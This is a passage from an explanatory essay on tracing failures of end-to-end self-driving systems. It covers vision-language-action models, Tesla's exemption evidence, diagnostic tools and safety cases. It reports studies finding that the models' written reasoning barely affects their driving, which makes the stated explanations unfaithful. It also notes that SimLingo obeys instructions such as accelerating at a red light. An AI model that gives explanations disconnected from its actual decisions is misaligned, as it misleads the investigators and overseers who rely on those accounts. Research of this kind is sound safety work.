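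TRIM, the lidar monitor described earlier, caught nearly all misses only when it also raised false alarms in most good frames. Its developers could define a miss by comparing the detector's list of objects with the labels, but if a network outputs only a path, someone must first decide which paths count as errors.

### Written reasoning

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces language and driving actions. Before they produce a path, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a sentence linking a decision to its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026) advertises these sentences as a way to inspect decisions and meet regulatory requirements. They would be very useful to an investigator if they described what actually determined the path.

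Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They kept the images the same and edited the model's own reasoning before it produced a path. Some edits reversed the decision, some inserted a decision from another scene, and others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters. Because any change of wording might shift the path slightly, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

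$$\Delta = D(\text{edited path}, \text{original path}) - D(\text{paraphrase path}, \text{original path})$$

where *D* is the distance between two paths. A large Δ would mean that the path depends on what the reasoning says. For scale, they also blanked the camera images. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras, and this held across the models and both sets of test data.

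The edited sentence contradicted the images, and a safe car should arguably trust its cameras, so the result should not be treated as evidence of bad driving. The sentence still fails as an explanation, because an investigator needs to know what the path depended on.

Manalu and colleagues also removed the object the model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared such images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. This is a fairer test because the images and the text can change together. If the stopped truck disappears and the car still nudges left, the truck was probably not the reason. They concluded from both kinds of test that the models' reasoning was only weakly coupled to their driving.

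*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that produces the path has access to everything the language part has processed, including the images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning. It can therefore work out a path without relying on the written reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the written reasoning had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path in any configuration it tried. For another model, OpenREAD, a small effect appeared only after the images were removed.

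Developers can train a model to make its reasoning and driving agree, as NVIDIA did in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). But agreement doesn't show that one caused the other, and a false explanation that always matches the driving may be harder to notice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) goes further by rewarding a model for faithful reasoning. It trains the model on American scenarios and tests it on about 20,000 German ones. The paper's measure of faithfulness relies on Google's Gemini model, so the result depends on how accurate Gemini's assessments are.

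A more promising idea is to let the text directly affect what the car does. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), the language model's statements about the scene become explicit constraints on the path. If the model reports a pedestrian ahead and the resulting constraint rules out a path, the log contains a real cause of the change. But if the model never mentions her, there is no constraint, and the log doesn't show why it is missing.

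### Tests of behaviour alone

Tesla's application for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules relies on evidence of how the car behaves. *Article 39* argues that how the network chooses a path is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". It reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance, and more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities without a safety-critical event.

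These tests are substantial, but they show little about what causes failures. Tesla reports a 98.9 per cent pass rate for 6,974 roundabout tests, which implies about 77 failures. The pass rate alone does not show whether the network missed a cyclist, misjudged a gap or chose the wrong lane. Zero collisions in 793,000 miles is also limited evidence of safety, because it is compatible with a true rate of one every 264,000 miles and drivers were supervising the car.

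Tesla also compared its whole fleet with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, and reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. As Tesla acknowledges, the comparison does not control for weather, lighting or traffic density. The figures therefore could not reveal a weakness in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. The fixed-route results are more useful here because Tesla sorts them by weather and time of day.

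Behavioural tests can identify a cause when engineers change one thing at a time. For example, they could simulate the same woman crossing with the sun high and then low. If the car stops only when the sun is high, low sun caused the failure. They could then repeat the low-sun run with a simulated camera that handles bright light better, which would help separate the camera's limits from the network's.

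Several diagnostic tools now try to identify the type of scene that causes errors, rather than the module at fault. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses an AI model to attribute a planner's collision to the foreground, the background or the weather. Mobileye's Meteor generates more specific hypotheses, for example that a model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs, and therefore gives too little weight to partly hidden people. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar cases, such as a visible torso without legs, and accepts the hypothesis if the model does significantly worse on them than on average.

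That tells developers what to collect for training, and it might have revealed the difficulty Cruise's system had with a woman lying in front of the car. But poor results on partly hidden people do not prove that the explanation is correct, because those people may also be smaller or darker in the image. Simulating the same person with and without visible legs would be a better test. Mobileye can generate controlled variations of a scene, but it has not published how often Meteor's explanations are right.

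### A safety case divided by function

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, applied the safety-case method to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. Since they could not divide the argument by conventional modules, they divided it into five functions:

- processing camera information properly
- reaching the destination
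- commenting on the driving situation
- aligning the model's actions
- rejecting dangerous instructions

They then considered what would happen if a function failed in each of nine situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. Two reusable argument patterns cover instructions from the user. Developers can use one to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. If someone tells the car to accelerate at a red light and it obeys, the developer can see that the claim about rejecting dangerous instructions at intersections is false.

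This links a failure to a specific part of the argument, but not to a specific part of the software. The same network may perform all five functions, so retraining it to reject more instructions could also change how it responds to pedestrians. The developer would have to repeat the tests for the other functions.

The claim about processing camera information most needs further work. The nine situations describe what the car is doing, not the weather or the light, so they would not prompt a developer to test whether the system detects pedestrians in low sun. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception, uncertainty and explainability to future work. The model's commentary would be poor evidence for the perception claim unless tests showed that the commentary reflected what the driving depended on.

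Evidence that the model rejects unsafe instructions is also incomplete. *SimLingo* (2025) reports that its model usually follows instructions even when they clearly contradict expert driving, such as accelerating at a red light. The paper counts this as success, apparently in a "dreamer mode" meant to test whether actions match language. The safety case assumes that the model is in "action mode", so this result does not necessarily contradict it. But a developer would need to show that the model rejects such instructions in action mode and cannot enter dreamer mode on the road.

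### Should rules favour traceable designs?

Kendall thinks it is "naive" to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that someone can trace an outcome to a single line of code or any other single cause. He argues for a "behavioral safety case" and says that engineers now have good tools for understanding learned systems. On this view, a rule requiring separate modules would exclude designs that might drive better. It would not guarantee safety either, since Uber's system was modular and still failed in Tempe, although it recorded very well how it failed.

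Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, took the opposite view in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo did not publish the comparison behind that statement, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants would favour its head start. Tesla and Wayve would just as clearly benefit from flexible rules.

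Making a driving system's decisions traceable does not necessarily make it drive worse. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an interpretable single-camera model that committed fewer infractions and completed more of the routes than the leading entries on a CARLA ranking. The result comes from a simulator, but it weakens the argument that developers must choose between performance and interpretability.

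Regulators could require companies to be able to investigate failures without prescribing an architecture. A company would have to record enough data to rerun the exact software version on a crash, and then show which changes to the scene or the system would have changed the car's path. A company with modules could compare their outputs, while one with a single network could rely on controlled reruns. Either should have to test an explanation before offering it as the cause, for instance by removing from the recorded scene the object the car supposedly reacted to. Japan's concern about finding the root cause of accidents in end-to-end systems could lead to a requirement like this, without forcing companies to build an object list.
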